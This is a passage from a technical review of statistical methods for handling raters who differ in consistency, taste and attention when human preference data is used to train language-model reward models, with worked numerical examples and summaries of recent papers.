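| Absolute judgements | Divisive responses from ones that everyone finds mediocre | Whether raters share the same standards |

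Recording which rater made each choice is probably the best place to start, because developers who pay raters usually already have this information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about raters can improve training noticeably, but that learning the best policy for a mixed population requires full feedback from each type of rater.

Attribute ratings are most useful when they come from both the rater and an expert. If the expert finds a factual error and the rater calls the answer accurate, the rater missed the error. If the rater marks the answer as inaccurate but still prefers it, accuracy had little influence on the choice. Asking for ratings before the comparison may draw raters' attention to accuracy, while asking afterwards invites them to justify their choice.

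Response times should be compared with the time it takes to read the answers. Two 400-word answers together take about three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both. But a quick choice between two short answers could reflect a strong preference, and a slow choice could mean that the rater took a break.

None of these data directly separates a shortcut from a taste. A rater who ignores accuracy to save time and one who doesn't care about it can make identical choices in every pair, repetition and triple, as long as checking the facts takes the same effort throughout. They would choose differently if checking were easy. A developer could mark the factual errors in a random half of the pairs and see whether the rater's choices change. If the rater's accuracy weight rises from 0 to 2 when the errors are marked, indifference is a poor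 explanation for the zero, though the rater may also have taken the marks as a sign that the developer wanted accuracy.

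## Which corrections for uneven consistency can be used in reward models?

If raters share the same tastes and differ only in how consistently they choose, a developer can estimate each rater's consistency, or scale, along with the reward. The fit then accounts for a tired rater choosing less consistently than a fresh one. Economists first developed such corrections for surveys, and several recent papers adapt them to language models. The methods differ mainly in whether they infer scale from a rater's profile, a rater's past choices, the overall pattern of wins, or the assessment of a judge who reads the responses.

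### Two models from econometrics

The heteroskedastic logit makes scale depend on observed traits. If z lists a person's traits, then

log-odds of A over B = exp(δ·z) × β·(x_A − x_B)

The exponential keeps the scale positive. A rater whose traits are all zero has a scale of 1, which fixes the unit. If the only trait is whether a rater has had training, δ = 0.7 means training doubles the scale. Features of the task, such as its position in a survey, can also go into z. Fitting the model requires a record of these traits for every choice, but not several choices from each rater. The model doesn't capture differences in scale that the traits don't predict.

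The scale-adjusted latent class model, which Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed in 2007, needs repeated choices instead of traits. It sorts people by taste and by scale at the same time. If π_cs is the share of people with tastes β_c and scale μ_s, the probability of one person's choices is

Σ_c Σ_s π_cs × P(choice 1 | μ_s β_c) × … × P(choice T | μ_s β_c)

Demand for health insurance in the United States shows why this could matter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one group gives a weight of 2 to a premium $100 a month lower and a weight of 1 to keeping their doctor. A second group has these weights swapped. In each group, half the people compare plans carefully and have a scale of 1, while the other half find the plans confusing and have a scale of 0.25.

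The scale-adjusted model describes everyone with four weights and one scale factor, while an ordinary latent class model would need four classes with eight weights. One of those classes would have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Its members would pay $50 a month to keep their doctor, exactly like the careful people with the same tastes, but an analyst might see the small weights and conclude that this class hardly cares what insurance costs.

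In a reward model, each taste class would need its own score function, while a second scale class adds only a scale factor and some class shares. The developer needs rater identifiers and several choices from each rater. The model also has to assume that when weights are all smaller by the same proportion, the cause is noise and not weaker preferences.

### Predicting scale from a rater's profile

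Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, bring the first of these ideas to reward models. A rater with profile x chooses A over B with probability

sigmoid(σ(x) × (r(A) − r(B)))

The reward r is a weighted sum of a language model's internal features, with weights θ. The scale is

σ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

where ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the profile and the fit estimates only γ. The part ψ₀ has no adjustable weight, and the model needs it for identification. Without it, doubling θ and halving γ would leave every probability unchanged. It also has to be something that the other profile features can't reproduce, or the same problem returns.

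The model is harder to fit than an ordinary logit because it multiplies two unknowns, a scale and a reward gap. Suppose the choices are fitted best when the product is 1. A scale of 0.5 with a gap of 2 then fits as well as a scale of 2 with a gap of 0.5. The midpoint, where both are 1.25, gives a product of about 1.56 and fits worse. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex in the two unknowns together, though it is convex in each one when the other is fixed.

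In each round, Liu and colleagues therefore take one gradient step in θ with γ fixed, and then one step in γ using the new θ. They prove that this converges to the true values as the data grow, if the starting point is close enough and the two sets of parameters don't interact too strongly. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards that account for the extra uncertainty from estimating scale.

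In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true parameters 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. Intervals for the rewards of particular responses contained the true values slightly less often, 91.7% to 95.3% of the time. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so these results show that the intervals work when the model's assumptions hold.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose roughly 1,500 raters reported their age, education, religion, experience with language models and other traits. Relative to the baseline group, scale was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for people fluent in English. The intervals are probably too narrow (0.183 to 0.192 for ages 35 to 44, for example), because the method treats all the comparisons as independent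 even though each rater supplied many of them.

The paper's main test on real prompts compares two ways of picking the best of several responses, one by the estimated reward and the other by the lower end of its confidence interval. Another reward model scored the chosen responses. Those picked by the lower end scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin, such as 249.7 against 244.3 when choosing among 128 responses. Both methods used the same scale-adjusted reward model, so the gain comes from taking uncertainty into account, not from correcting for scale. Measuring the benefit of the scale adjustment would require a comparison with a pooled Bradley-Terry model.

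Liu and colleagues interpret scale as rationality or expertise, and they allow it to be negative for raters who tend to choose the worse response. Allowing negative scales is risky when raters disagree about which response is better. Suppose older raters give brevity a weight of 1 and younger raters give it −1. If older raters are the baseline, with a scale fixed at 1, the model fits perfectly by giving brevity a weight of 1 and younger raters a scale of −1. It then counts every long answer that a younger rater picks as evidence for short ones. If younger raters are the baseline instead, the fit is just as good but the reward favours long answers, so the choice of baseline would decide whose taste the language model learns.

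### Giving each rater a slope

A developer who knows which rater made each choice can estimate scale without relying on profiles. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for a dataset of psychiatric decisions. Eight clinicians rated the five possible answers to each of 57 ambiguous questions from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the ratings into pairwise choices, dropped ties, and fitted a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model:

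P(i over j, for rater a) = sigmoid(γ_a + α_a × (β_i − β_j))

Here β_i is the value of answer i, the slope α_a is the rater's scale, and γ_a is an offset. A penalty pulls every slope towards 1 and every offset towards 0, so a rater with little data stays close to the average. The researchers also kept slopes between 0.5 and 2 to stop the model from fitting contradictory choices with an extreme slope. The final preference probabilities use only the β's.

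The offset γ_a makes sense in a model of pairwise choices only if the order of the two answers means something. If the answers are equally good and γ_a is 1, the formula gives i a 73% chance of beating j, but swapping the labels gives j that same chance of beating i. In comparisons of AI responses, for example, i could always be the response on the left, and γ_a would then measure a rater's habit of picking that side.

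Lamparth and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with the ordinary one by checking where each ranked the answer that the question's author considered best. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three, whereas the ordinary model sometimes ranked it last or second to last. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because some raters had also written questions and the researchers themselves call the measure less than ideal. They consider most differences between the clinicians legitimate, since some experts are stricter than others, and they aimed to smooth the data slightly without removing those differences.

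Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a similar idea to a reward model that has already been trained. The method needs numerical ratings and models each one as

rating = slope × reward + offset + noise

It first fits a separate line for each rater. Lines based on few ratings are unreliable, so it then moves each slope towards the average:

new slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope

ω = B / (B + V)

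B is the variance of true slopes between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, a rater's own estimate is 20, and B and V are both 25. Then ω is 0.5 and the new slope is 15. With four times as many ratings, V would fall to about 6 and the new slope would be 18. Offsets are adjusted the same way. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes shrinkage, because the data determine how far to move each estimate.

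On PRISM, the method reduced the typical error in predicting 1,394 people's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or by 8.6%. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction was 7.6%.

Most of this gain has little to do with consistency. Adjusting only the offsets gave 7.5%, and adding the slopes contributed about one percentage point. An offset describes how generous a rater is, and it cancels when the same rater compares two responses. The slope isn't quite the scale of a choice model either. Someone who rates two responses 20 and 80 has a steeper slope than someone who rates them 45 and 55, but both may pick the same response every time.

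The correction also leaves the shared reward model unchanged, including any bias it acquired from pooling. A line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses scores higher, so the share of choices predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. In another test, Raj reports gains of 9 and 13 percentage points from training new language models on preference pairs relabelled with corrected rewards. But uncorrected rewards might have produced the same labels, because the correction doesn't change which response scores higher.

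The method starts to help at about five ratings per rater, and with about three it does worse than the average line. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that shrinkage pulls unusual raters towards the average, which could hurt minorities who contribute few ratings. On a dataset with ordered categories instead of numerical scores, the method gained almost nothing (0.5%, when a formula had predicted 18%). With some reward models trained to score coherence, it more than doubled the error.

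Raj also found that, of six traits in PRISM, including age, education and fluency in English, only gender had a statistically significant association with the raters' lines. Gender was associated with the offset and explained less than 2% of the variation. This suggests that a rater's own history is a better guide to how they use a rating scale than their profile is. It doesn't contradict the age differences that Liu and colleagues found, because rating slopes and choice scales are different quantities.

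### Changing the curve for everyone

Many preference datasets contain neither rater profiles nor rater identifiers. A developer can still allow for uneven consistency by replacing the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve, because a mixture of consistent and erratic raters produces a curve of a different shape.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), where a response's implicit reward r is the logarithm of how much training has raised its probability, and a fixed number β converts reward gaps into log-odds. MixDPO draws β from a distribution:

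P(A over B) = average over β of sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Training fits the shape of β's distribution along with the language model. In one version, β is lognormal and the method averages over 16 random draws. In the other, β follows a gamma distribution, which allows an exact formula. Training takes about 2% longer with the lognormal version and 10% longer with the gamma version.

MixDPO takes its name from mixed logit, where each attribute's weight can vary separately, but it models differences in scale and not in taste. A single positive number multiplies the whole reward gap, so in the model all raters prefer the same response and differ only in how reliably they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their approach as modelling how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality. MixDPO also averages over this number separately for each comparison, so it doesn't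 use the information that several choices came from the same rater.

GPT-4-Turbo judged the models' answers after preference training against the same models' answers before it. The table shows how often the answers after training won.

| Data | Base model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
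| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Five of the twelve differences from DPO were statistically significant. Three were gains, all with Pythia, and two were large losses for the gamma version on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The lognormal version looks safer, since it never did worse than DPO. Some of its advantage may come from a better average β, because β was fixed at 0.1 in ordinary DPO but could change in MixDPO.

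Imai and colleagues also suggest that the variance of the learned β measures how much preference strength varies in a dataset. But β has no natural unit, so halving every β and doubling every reward gap cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the choice probabilities. On Anthropic HH, β had both a lower mean and a lower variance than on the other datasets, so units could explain part of the difference in variance. The spread of β relative to its mean would be a better measure.

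Kallus goes further with semiparametric preference optimisation, which assumes no particular curve, only that the probability of choosing A rises with A's lead in reward. One version sorts the comparisons by the current reward gap, fits the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed choices, adjusts the language model with that curve held fixed, and repeats. A second version estimates the curve from local averages. A third skips the curve and trains the model to give larger gaps to pairs in which the first response is more likely to win.

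Even a curve this flexible can't compensate for every distortion of the rewards, because the gaps between rewards have to add up. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of the raters have a scale of 3 and half have a scale of 0.2. Raters pick A over B 75.1% of the time and B over C equally often, so the two gaps are equal, and A's lead over C must be twice as large. If raters pick A over C 79.8% of the time, the curve has to assign 79.8% to the doubled gap. With enough varied comparisons, the method can recover the spacing of the rewards up to a common unit. The unit doesn't matter if the developer fixes the average KL divergence.

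Kallus tested the idea on simulated choices whose curve was flat near zero, so small differences in reward hardly affected the choices. In a small simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. DPO got worse as the curve became less logistic, while the version with local averages remained the best. A test with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, in which another reward model generated the choices, gave similar results, but it had only four runs, and the two versions that estimate a curve were less stable. The experiments show that the method can correct a wrong curve, but not how much it would help with human raters.

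The method works with ordinary anonymous comparisons, but it requires the same curve to hold for every pair. It can't correct for raters who choose less consistently on difficult prompts, because the curve would then depend on the prompt. It also can't correct for ignored attributes. In the example where 40% of raters never check the facts, the polished answer does slightly better against a plain answer than the accurate one does, but it loses to the accurate one in a direct comparison. No rising curve can fit both results.

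Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, that raters choose the better response more than half the time but the curve may differ from pair to pair. This would allow for difficult prompts. But it would then be possible to infer from the choices only which response is better, and generally not by how much, while training also requires the size of the gaps.

### Letting a judge decide which choices to trust

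The methods so far infer scale from the choices or the people who made them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead ask a language model to judge whether a choice looks like the result of a cognitive bias. One example is the conjunction fallacy, where people consider it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability of bias, the choice gets the scale

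β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a scale of 0.02 and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. The judge evaluates the response the rater chose, so a choice that avoids the fallacy still counts fully even though the question invites the fallacy.

Suppose raters choose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. When both answers have the same score, each choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to that choice's β. The correct answer therefore ends up with the higher reward, against the raters' majority, only if the judge gives its choices more than three times the β of the others.

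Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Ordinary training on the raters' choices lowered its accuracy to 1.8%, while training on the same choices with the judge's adjustments raised it to 67.6%. The adjusted training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%.

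How well the method works depends heavily on the judge, which in this test was another version of Mistral-7B. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. These figures also benefited from some correct answers, because the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reversed its scores there. They also chose k and θ on questions with known answers. They compared the method with fixed and random values of β, so we don't know whether training on the judge's own preferred answers would have been simpler and equally effective.

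Unlike these questions, many requests to a language model have no correct answer. A judge might call a preference for long or reassuring answers a bias when the rater sincerely likes them. Horter and colleagues discuss this risk of paternalism and defend their approach as limited to situations where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limit seems reasonable for the conjunction fallacy, but it gives little guidance on tone or length.

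### Consistent choices can be bad choices

The methods that estimate a scale for each rater or group, except the bias judge, give more weight to consistent choices. This is efficient when everyone has the same tastes, because less noisy choices are better evidence about the same reward. But when tastes differ, it increases the influence of consistent raters. In the earlier example with scales of 3 and 0.5, a consistent rater counted as much as six erratic ones in a pooled fit, provided the gaps were small. In a fit that estimates the scales, that rater counts as much as 36 erratic ones, because the weight is proportional to the square of the scale.

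Such a correction can go badly wrong when some raters nearly always pick the longer response. Suppose 70% of raters pick the more accurate response 73% of the time and ignore length, while the other 30% pick the longer response 99% of the time and ignore accuracy. Half of the pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in length. The table shows the weights that three models would estimate with unlimited data.

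| Model | Weight of accuracy | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| One reward, with each group's scale between 0.5 and 2 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| One reward, with no limits on scale | 0 | 4.6 |

With no limits on scale, the correction produces a reward model that ignores accuracy completely. It gives the length raters a scale of 1 and everyone else a scale of 0, as if 70% of raters had chosen at random. A single reward function can't explain both groups, and explaining the nearly perfect choices of the minority improves the fit more than explaining the noisier choices of the majority. In this example, that happens as soon as the length raters make up more than about 15% of the total. Limits like those that Lamparth and colleagues placed on their slopes reduce the damage, but length still gets almost five times the weight of accuracy. (This calculation leaves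 out their penalty on extreme slopes, which would reduce it further.)

MixDPO and the semiparametric method don't estimate a separate scale for each group, so they don't single out the length raters in this way. They don't remove those raters' influence either. In this example, accurate responses win 66% of the pairs that differ in accuracy and longer responses win 65% of the pairs that differ in length, so any method that applies one rising curve to these pairs will give the two attributes similar weights.

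A scale-adjusted latent class model with two taste classes would avoid the worst result, since it could give each group its own weights. The developer would then have to decide how much each class should count. Consistency would not help with that decision, but pairs that an expert has checked for accuracy would. On those pairs, the majority would pick the accurate response 73% of the time and the length raters 50% of the time, so the raters with the highest estimated scale would be the worst judges of accuracy.

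## Which corrections for ignored or dominant attributes can be used in reward models?

Adjusting a rater's scale can't correct for an attribute the rater ignored, because scale multiplies every weight and a weight of zero stays zero. Developers instead have to estimate which raters consider which attributes. Health economists do this with latent class models, which need a list of attributes for every option and several choices from every person. A neural reward model takes raw text as input instead of a list of attributes, and preference datasets often don't record who made each choice.

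Missing rater identifiers are the easier problem to fix, because developers usually know which raters they paid. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used two public datasets with rater identifiers. In one, 40 workers each compared about 4,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In the other, PRISM, the raters they kept averaged only seven conversations each. The Reddit dataset would be large enough to fit an attendance model with several attributes, but PRISM probably wouldn't be.

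### Turning text into attributes

Developers can ask people to judge the attributes. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) does this for simulated agents. People judge which of two clips shows more of an attribute, and a model trained on their judgements scores each attribute between 0 and 1. The same approach should work for text, but the judgements need to come from people other than the raters under study, because someone who has just judged accuracy is less likely to ignore it.

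The developer also has to choose the right attributes. In experiments on image generation, *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) found that detailed feedback can help when the relevant attributes are known, but can make a reward model worse when the scored attributes don't match the preferences it should learn. Chidambaram and colleagues object that such ratings cost more than simple choices, and that developers must choose the attributes before collecting data, even though the cultural and political factors that shape preferences are hard to anticipate.

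Raters' written explanations could suggest attributes that the developer hadn't thought of. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these explanations are expensive and that few datasets include them. AI-written explanations are cheaper but less reliable. When the researchers tested models that write a critique before choosing a response, roughly 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. A model that predicts choices well may therefore score attributes poorly.

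Once people have scored some responses, the developer can train a reward model with a separate output, or head, for each attribute and use it to score the rest. But if accurate answers in the training data are usually long, the accuracy head may partly measure length. *RATE* (2024) warns that a correlation between a reward and an attribute can misrepresent what a reward model responds to, and recommends estimating how the reward would change if only that attribute changed. A developer could test an accuracy head by lengthening answers without changing their facts and checking that the scores stay about the same.

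Developers can also look for attributes inside the language model with a sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features most related to people's preferences. In a test on truthfulness, four of the top ten features concerned whether a statement is correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature covers calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, which is more like a topic than an attribute. Two answers to the same maths question would probably both activate it, so it may not help explain why a rater preferred one of them.

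### A proposed attendance model for raters

Nobody seems to have published an attendance model for reward modelling, so the version below is a proposal. Suppose every response has a score on each of K attributes. The switch δ_ck is 1 if raters with attendance pattern c consider attribute k, and 0 if they ignore it. Let d_tk be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one on attribute k in a rater's choice t. Then

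P(choice t | c) = sigmoid(Σ_k δ_ck β_k d_tk)

The developer can estimate the weights β and the share π_c of each pattern by expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates the probability that each rater has each pattern:

h_c = π_c × P(choice 1 | c) × … × P(choice T | c) / (the same product, summed over all patterns)

The maximisation step sets each π_c to the average of h_c across raters. It then refits β with a logit in which each rater's choices appear once per pattern, weighted by h_c, with the attributes ignored in that pattern set to zero. The fit never gets worse between rounds, but the algorithm can converge on a poor solution, so the developer should try several starting points.

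Suppose the current estimates are that accuracy has a weight of 2 and that 40% of raters ignore it. In pairs that differ only in accuracy, raters who consider accuracy pick the accurate answer 88.1% of the time, and raters who ignore it do so 50% of the time. For a rater who picks the accurate answer in m of T such pairs, the odds of ignoring accuracy are

(0.4/0.6) × (0.5/0.881)^m × (0.5/0.119)^(T−m)

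The odds are about 51 to 1 (a probability of 98%) for 5 of 10 pairs, and 0.90 to 1 (47%) for 2 of 3 pairs.

| Accurate answers picked | Probability that the rater ignores accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 47% |
| 5 of 10 | 98% |
| 6 of 10 | 87% |
| 7 of 10 | 48% |
| 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.2% |

Three pairs barely change the initial 40% probability that a rater ignores accuracy. If the developer assigned each rater to the more likely group, they would misclassify half of the raters who ignore accuracy after three pairs, and 17% after ten. The maximisation step avoids this sorting by partially counting each rater's choices. When it re-estimates the accuracy weight, it counts the choices of the rater who preferred the more accurate response in 5 of 10 pairs at 2% of their normal weight, and those of the rater who did so in 2 of 3 pairs at 53%.

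Errors in the attribute scores make raters who consider an attribute look as if they ignore it. With ten pairs and no such errors, sorting would misclassify only 2% of the raters who consider accuracy. If the scores are wrong about which answer is more accurate in 15% of pairs, the same cut-off would misclassify 19% of them.

Dominant attributes need an extra class. A rater who always picks the longer response fits the pattern that considers only length, but this model gives the same length weight to everyone who considers length, including raters who care about it only slightly. Health researchers' dominance classes solve this by giving raters who care only about length a separate, much larger weight.

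### Weak tastes and overlapping attributes

Because the weights are shared, the model above can also mistake a low weight for no weight, the same problem that inflated estimates of non-attendance in health surveys. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 picks the accurate answer 62% of the time. After ten pairs, there is a 56% chance that the model would assign this rater a probability above one half of ignoring accuracy. If the developer then "restored" the missing weight, it would be four times too large.

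The model should therefore let weights vary continuously among the raters who consider an attribute. For each rater and each pattern of considered and ignored attributes, it would average the probability of the rater's whole series of choices over many random draws of the weights. Five attributes give 32 patterns, so with 500 draws for each, the model evaluates every rater's choices 16,000 times per round instead of 32. This is practical if the attribute scores are fixed, because each evaluation is a short sum. It takes much more compute if the developer also retrains the network that produces the scores.

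The larger problem is the amount of data needed. A developer would need one rater to compare about 64 pairs that differ only in accuracy to have an even chance of distinguishing a weight of 0.5 from zero at the 5% significance level.

Discovered attributes add another problem because they can overlap. Suppose two features both measure accuracy and always agree, and every rater gives accuracy a total weight of 2. The attendance model fits the choices equally well in each of these cases:

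- every rater gives both features a weight of 1;
- every rater gives one feature a weight of 2 and ignores the other;
- both features have a weight of 2, and half of the raters ignore one while the other half ignore the other.

The estimated share of raters who ignore a given feature could therefore be 0%, 50% or 100%, even though nobody ignores accuracy. Overlap can also make differences in taste look like ignored features. If half of the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and half give it 0.5, the model fits perfectly with feature weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and an estimate that half of the raters ignore the second feature.

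If two features always favor the same response, collecting more choices won't show which one a rater ignores. Developers can merge overlapping features, or use a single switch for a group of related features, so that the model assumes a rater considers either all of them or none. They would still need continuous weights to allow for differences in taste.

### Rater-specific weights on shared rewards

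LoRe, the method that Bose and colleagues propose, needs rater identifiers but no list of attributes. It learns B reward heads that all raters share, and gives each rater their own weights on these heads:

reward for rater i = w_i1 × R₁ + … + w_iB × R_B

A rater's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. Training fits the heads and the weights together by minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a new rater, the developer keeps the heads fixed and fits only the weights. The table shows how often the method predicted new choices correctly, averaged over raters from the training data and new raters.

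| Data | Pooled Bradley-Terry | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters with very different tastes | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Simulated raters with similar tastes | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training rater | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, about 4 comparisons per rater | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, since four comparisons reveal little about a person's tastes. Giving each rater another rater's weights would show how much of the gain comes from individual differences.

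LoRe can represent raters who ignore an attribute, but it doesn't identify them. Suppose some raters have the reward 2 × accuracy + polish, while others ignore accuracy and care only about polish. LoRe could fit both groups perfectly with these two heads:

R₁ = polish + 4 × accuracy

R₂ = polish − 4 × accuracy

Raters who consider accuracy would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and those who ignore it completely would have weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so a rater can ignore an attribute without having a weight of zero. A weight of zero on an unlabelled head also doesn't mean that a rater ignores any particular attribute.

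*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the method by allowing negative weights and keeping the heads fixed as values change over time, so that only the weights of new raters have to be fitted. The paper cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights. The personal reward models then form a jury that votes on candidate answers. The demonstration uses simulated people with moral values from different centuries, so it doesn't test how well the weights describe real raters.

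In *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to use travellers' personal characteristics to predict the weight each traveller gives to each attribute, then used those weights in an ordinary logit. On Swiss travel data, the combined model predicted choices better than the standard logits they tested. A similar network could predict which attributes a rater considers, which would help with raters who have made few choices.

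Attendance may also depend on the task. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates a single level of attentiveness for each user, but suggests that people may read less carefully when responses are long. An attendance model could use response length to predict whether a rater checks the facts.

### Mixtures of language models

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, also works without a list of attributes. It assumes that there are K types of rater and trains a language model for each. The expectation step uses the same formula as the proposed attendance model, with rater types in place of attendance patterns. The maximisation step trains each language model on all raters' choices, weighting each choice by the probability that the rater who made it belongs to that model's type.

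They tested it on simulated raters from four countries, who each answered 32 opinion questions. Compared with ordinary DPO, the best model for each country was more accurate for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. They then combined the models into one that limits how badly it does for any type of rater. This reduced the largest shortfall relative to the best model for each type from 3.18 to 1.73. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its starting point and that real tastes probably vary continuously.

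EM-DPO could discover a type of rater that ignores accuracy, but it would represent that type as a whole language model, with no separate accuracy weight to restore. The developer could give the type less influence, but that would also reduce the influence of those raters' preferences about everything else.

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, fit a similar mixture but assign each comparison to a type without using the rater's other choices. In the accuracy example, one accurate pick implies a 27% probability that the rater ignores accuracy, and one inaccurate pick implies 74%. For a rater with five picks of each kind, their method would assign 27% to each accurate pick and 74% to each inaccurate one, although the ten picks together imply 98%.

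One of their experiments trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from simulated preferences for positive sentiment, informativeness and correct grammar. A three-head mixture scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The heads hardly specialised. Their average probabilities on the kinds of preference they were each supposed to match were 31%, 34% and 35%, close to the initial third. Fixing each head's share at a third gave almost the same scores, so most of the gain probably came from having several heads.

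A second version lets the shares depend on the prompt. With prompts for both film and book reviews, it raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. This version is useful when tastes differ by topic, but it can't distinguish between two raters who respond differently to the same prompt unless the model also receives information about them.

Raters' preferences can sometimes be recovered without knowing who made each choice. In a toy example with two simulated people, Dumoulin and colleagues recovered both people's preferences by fitting a mixture of two types to anonymous choices. But they knew how many types there were and how each type chose, which a developer normally doesn't know.

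### Rewards in order of priority

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, tackle dominant attributes directly. Their method, LORI, learns several reward functions in order of priority. A is clearly better than B on function i with probability

sigmoid(α_i × (r_i(A) − r_i(B) − ε_i))

where ε_i is the smallest difference that matters and α_i controls how consistent the choices are. The probability that B is clearly better has the same form, and the remaining probability is a tie. A lower-priority function matters only after a tie on all the higher ones, so with two functions

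P(A over B) = P(A better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(A better on 2)

With a single function and ε = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Unlike a single score, LORI can also fit the cyclic choices of the rater in the earlier example, who ignores a difference of one factual error. With thresholds of 1.5 errors and 1 point of readability, and an α of 5 for both, LORI gives each of the rater's three choices a probability of 92%.

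The researchers tested LORI on simulated cancer treatments, where the first priority was to keep the white blood cell count high enough and the second was to shrink the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a method that learns a single reward. The simulated preferences followed LORI's own formula, so the result mainly shows that LORI can recover such priorities when they exist.

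They also applied LORI to 2.45 million comparisons implied by liver allocations in the United States. They measured need by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how much longer the patient would live with one. A single reward made each day of need worth 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. Under LORI, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days. This fits the allocation procedure, in which the sickest patients get the first offers and doctors then decide whether to accept. The priority given to need may therefore come from these rules and not from how any one person weighs need against benefit.

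LORI could in principle learn from text, because its reward functions can be neural networks and it needs no list of attributes. But it fits one order of priorities to all raters. If 30% of raters put length first and the rest put accuracy first, the developer would need a mixture of LORI models and rater identifiers. Standard RLHF also maximises a single score, so training a language model on rewards in order of priority would require a different algorithm. Hüyük and colleagues used such an algorithm in their cancer simulation.

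### Restore the weight or leave it at zero?

Even with a perfect attendance model, the developer must decide what weight to give an attribute for the raters who ignore it. In the earlier example, where 40% of raters ignore accuracy, the developer can give those raters the same accuracy weight as the others and use 2 × accuracy + polish, or keep their weight at zero and use the average across all raters, 1.2 × accuracy + polish.

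The table compares these rewards for three answers and shows each answer's share after training with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, if all three were equally common before training. The last column uses the weights 1.06 and 0.93 from the earlier pooled Bradley-Terry fit.

| Answer (accuracy, polish) | Weight restored | Weight left at zero | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (1, 0) | 2.00 → 73% | 1.20 → 15% | 1.06 → 13% |
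| Balanced (0.7, 0.5) | 1.90 → 27% | 1.34 → 62% | 1.21 → 57% |
| Smooth (0.2, 1) | 1.40 → 0.2% | 1.24 → 23% | 1.14 → 30% |

Leaving the weight at zero gives much the same result as the pooled fit, so in this example the extra identifiers, attribute scores and computation make a large difference only if the developer restores the weight.

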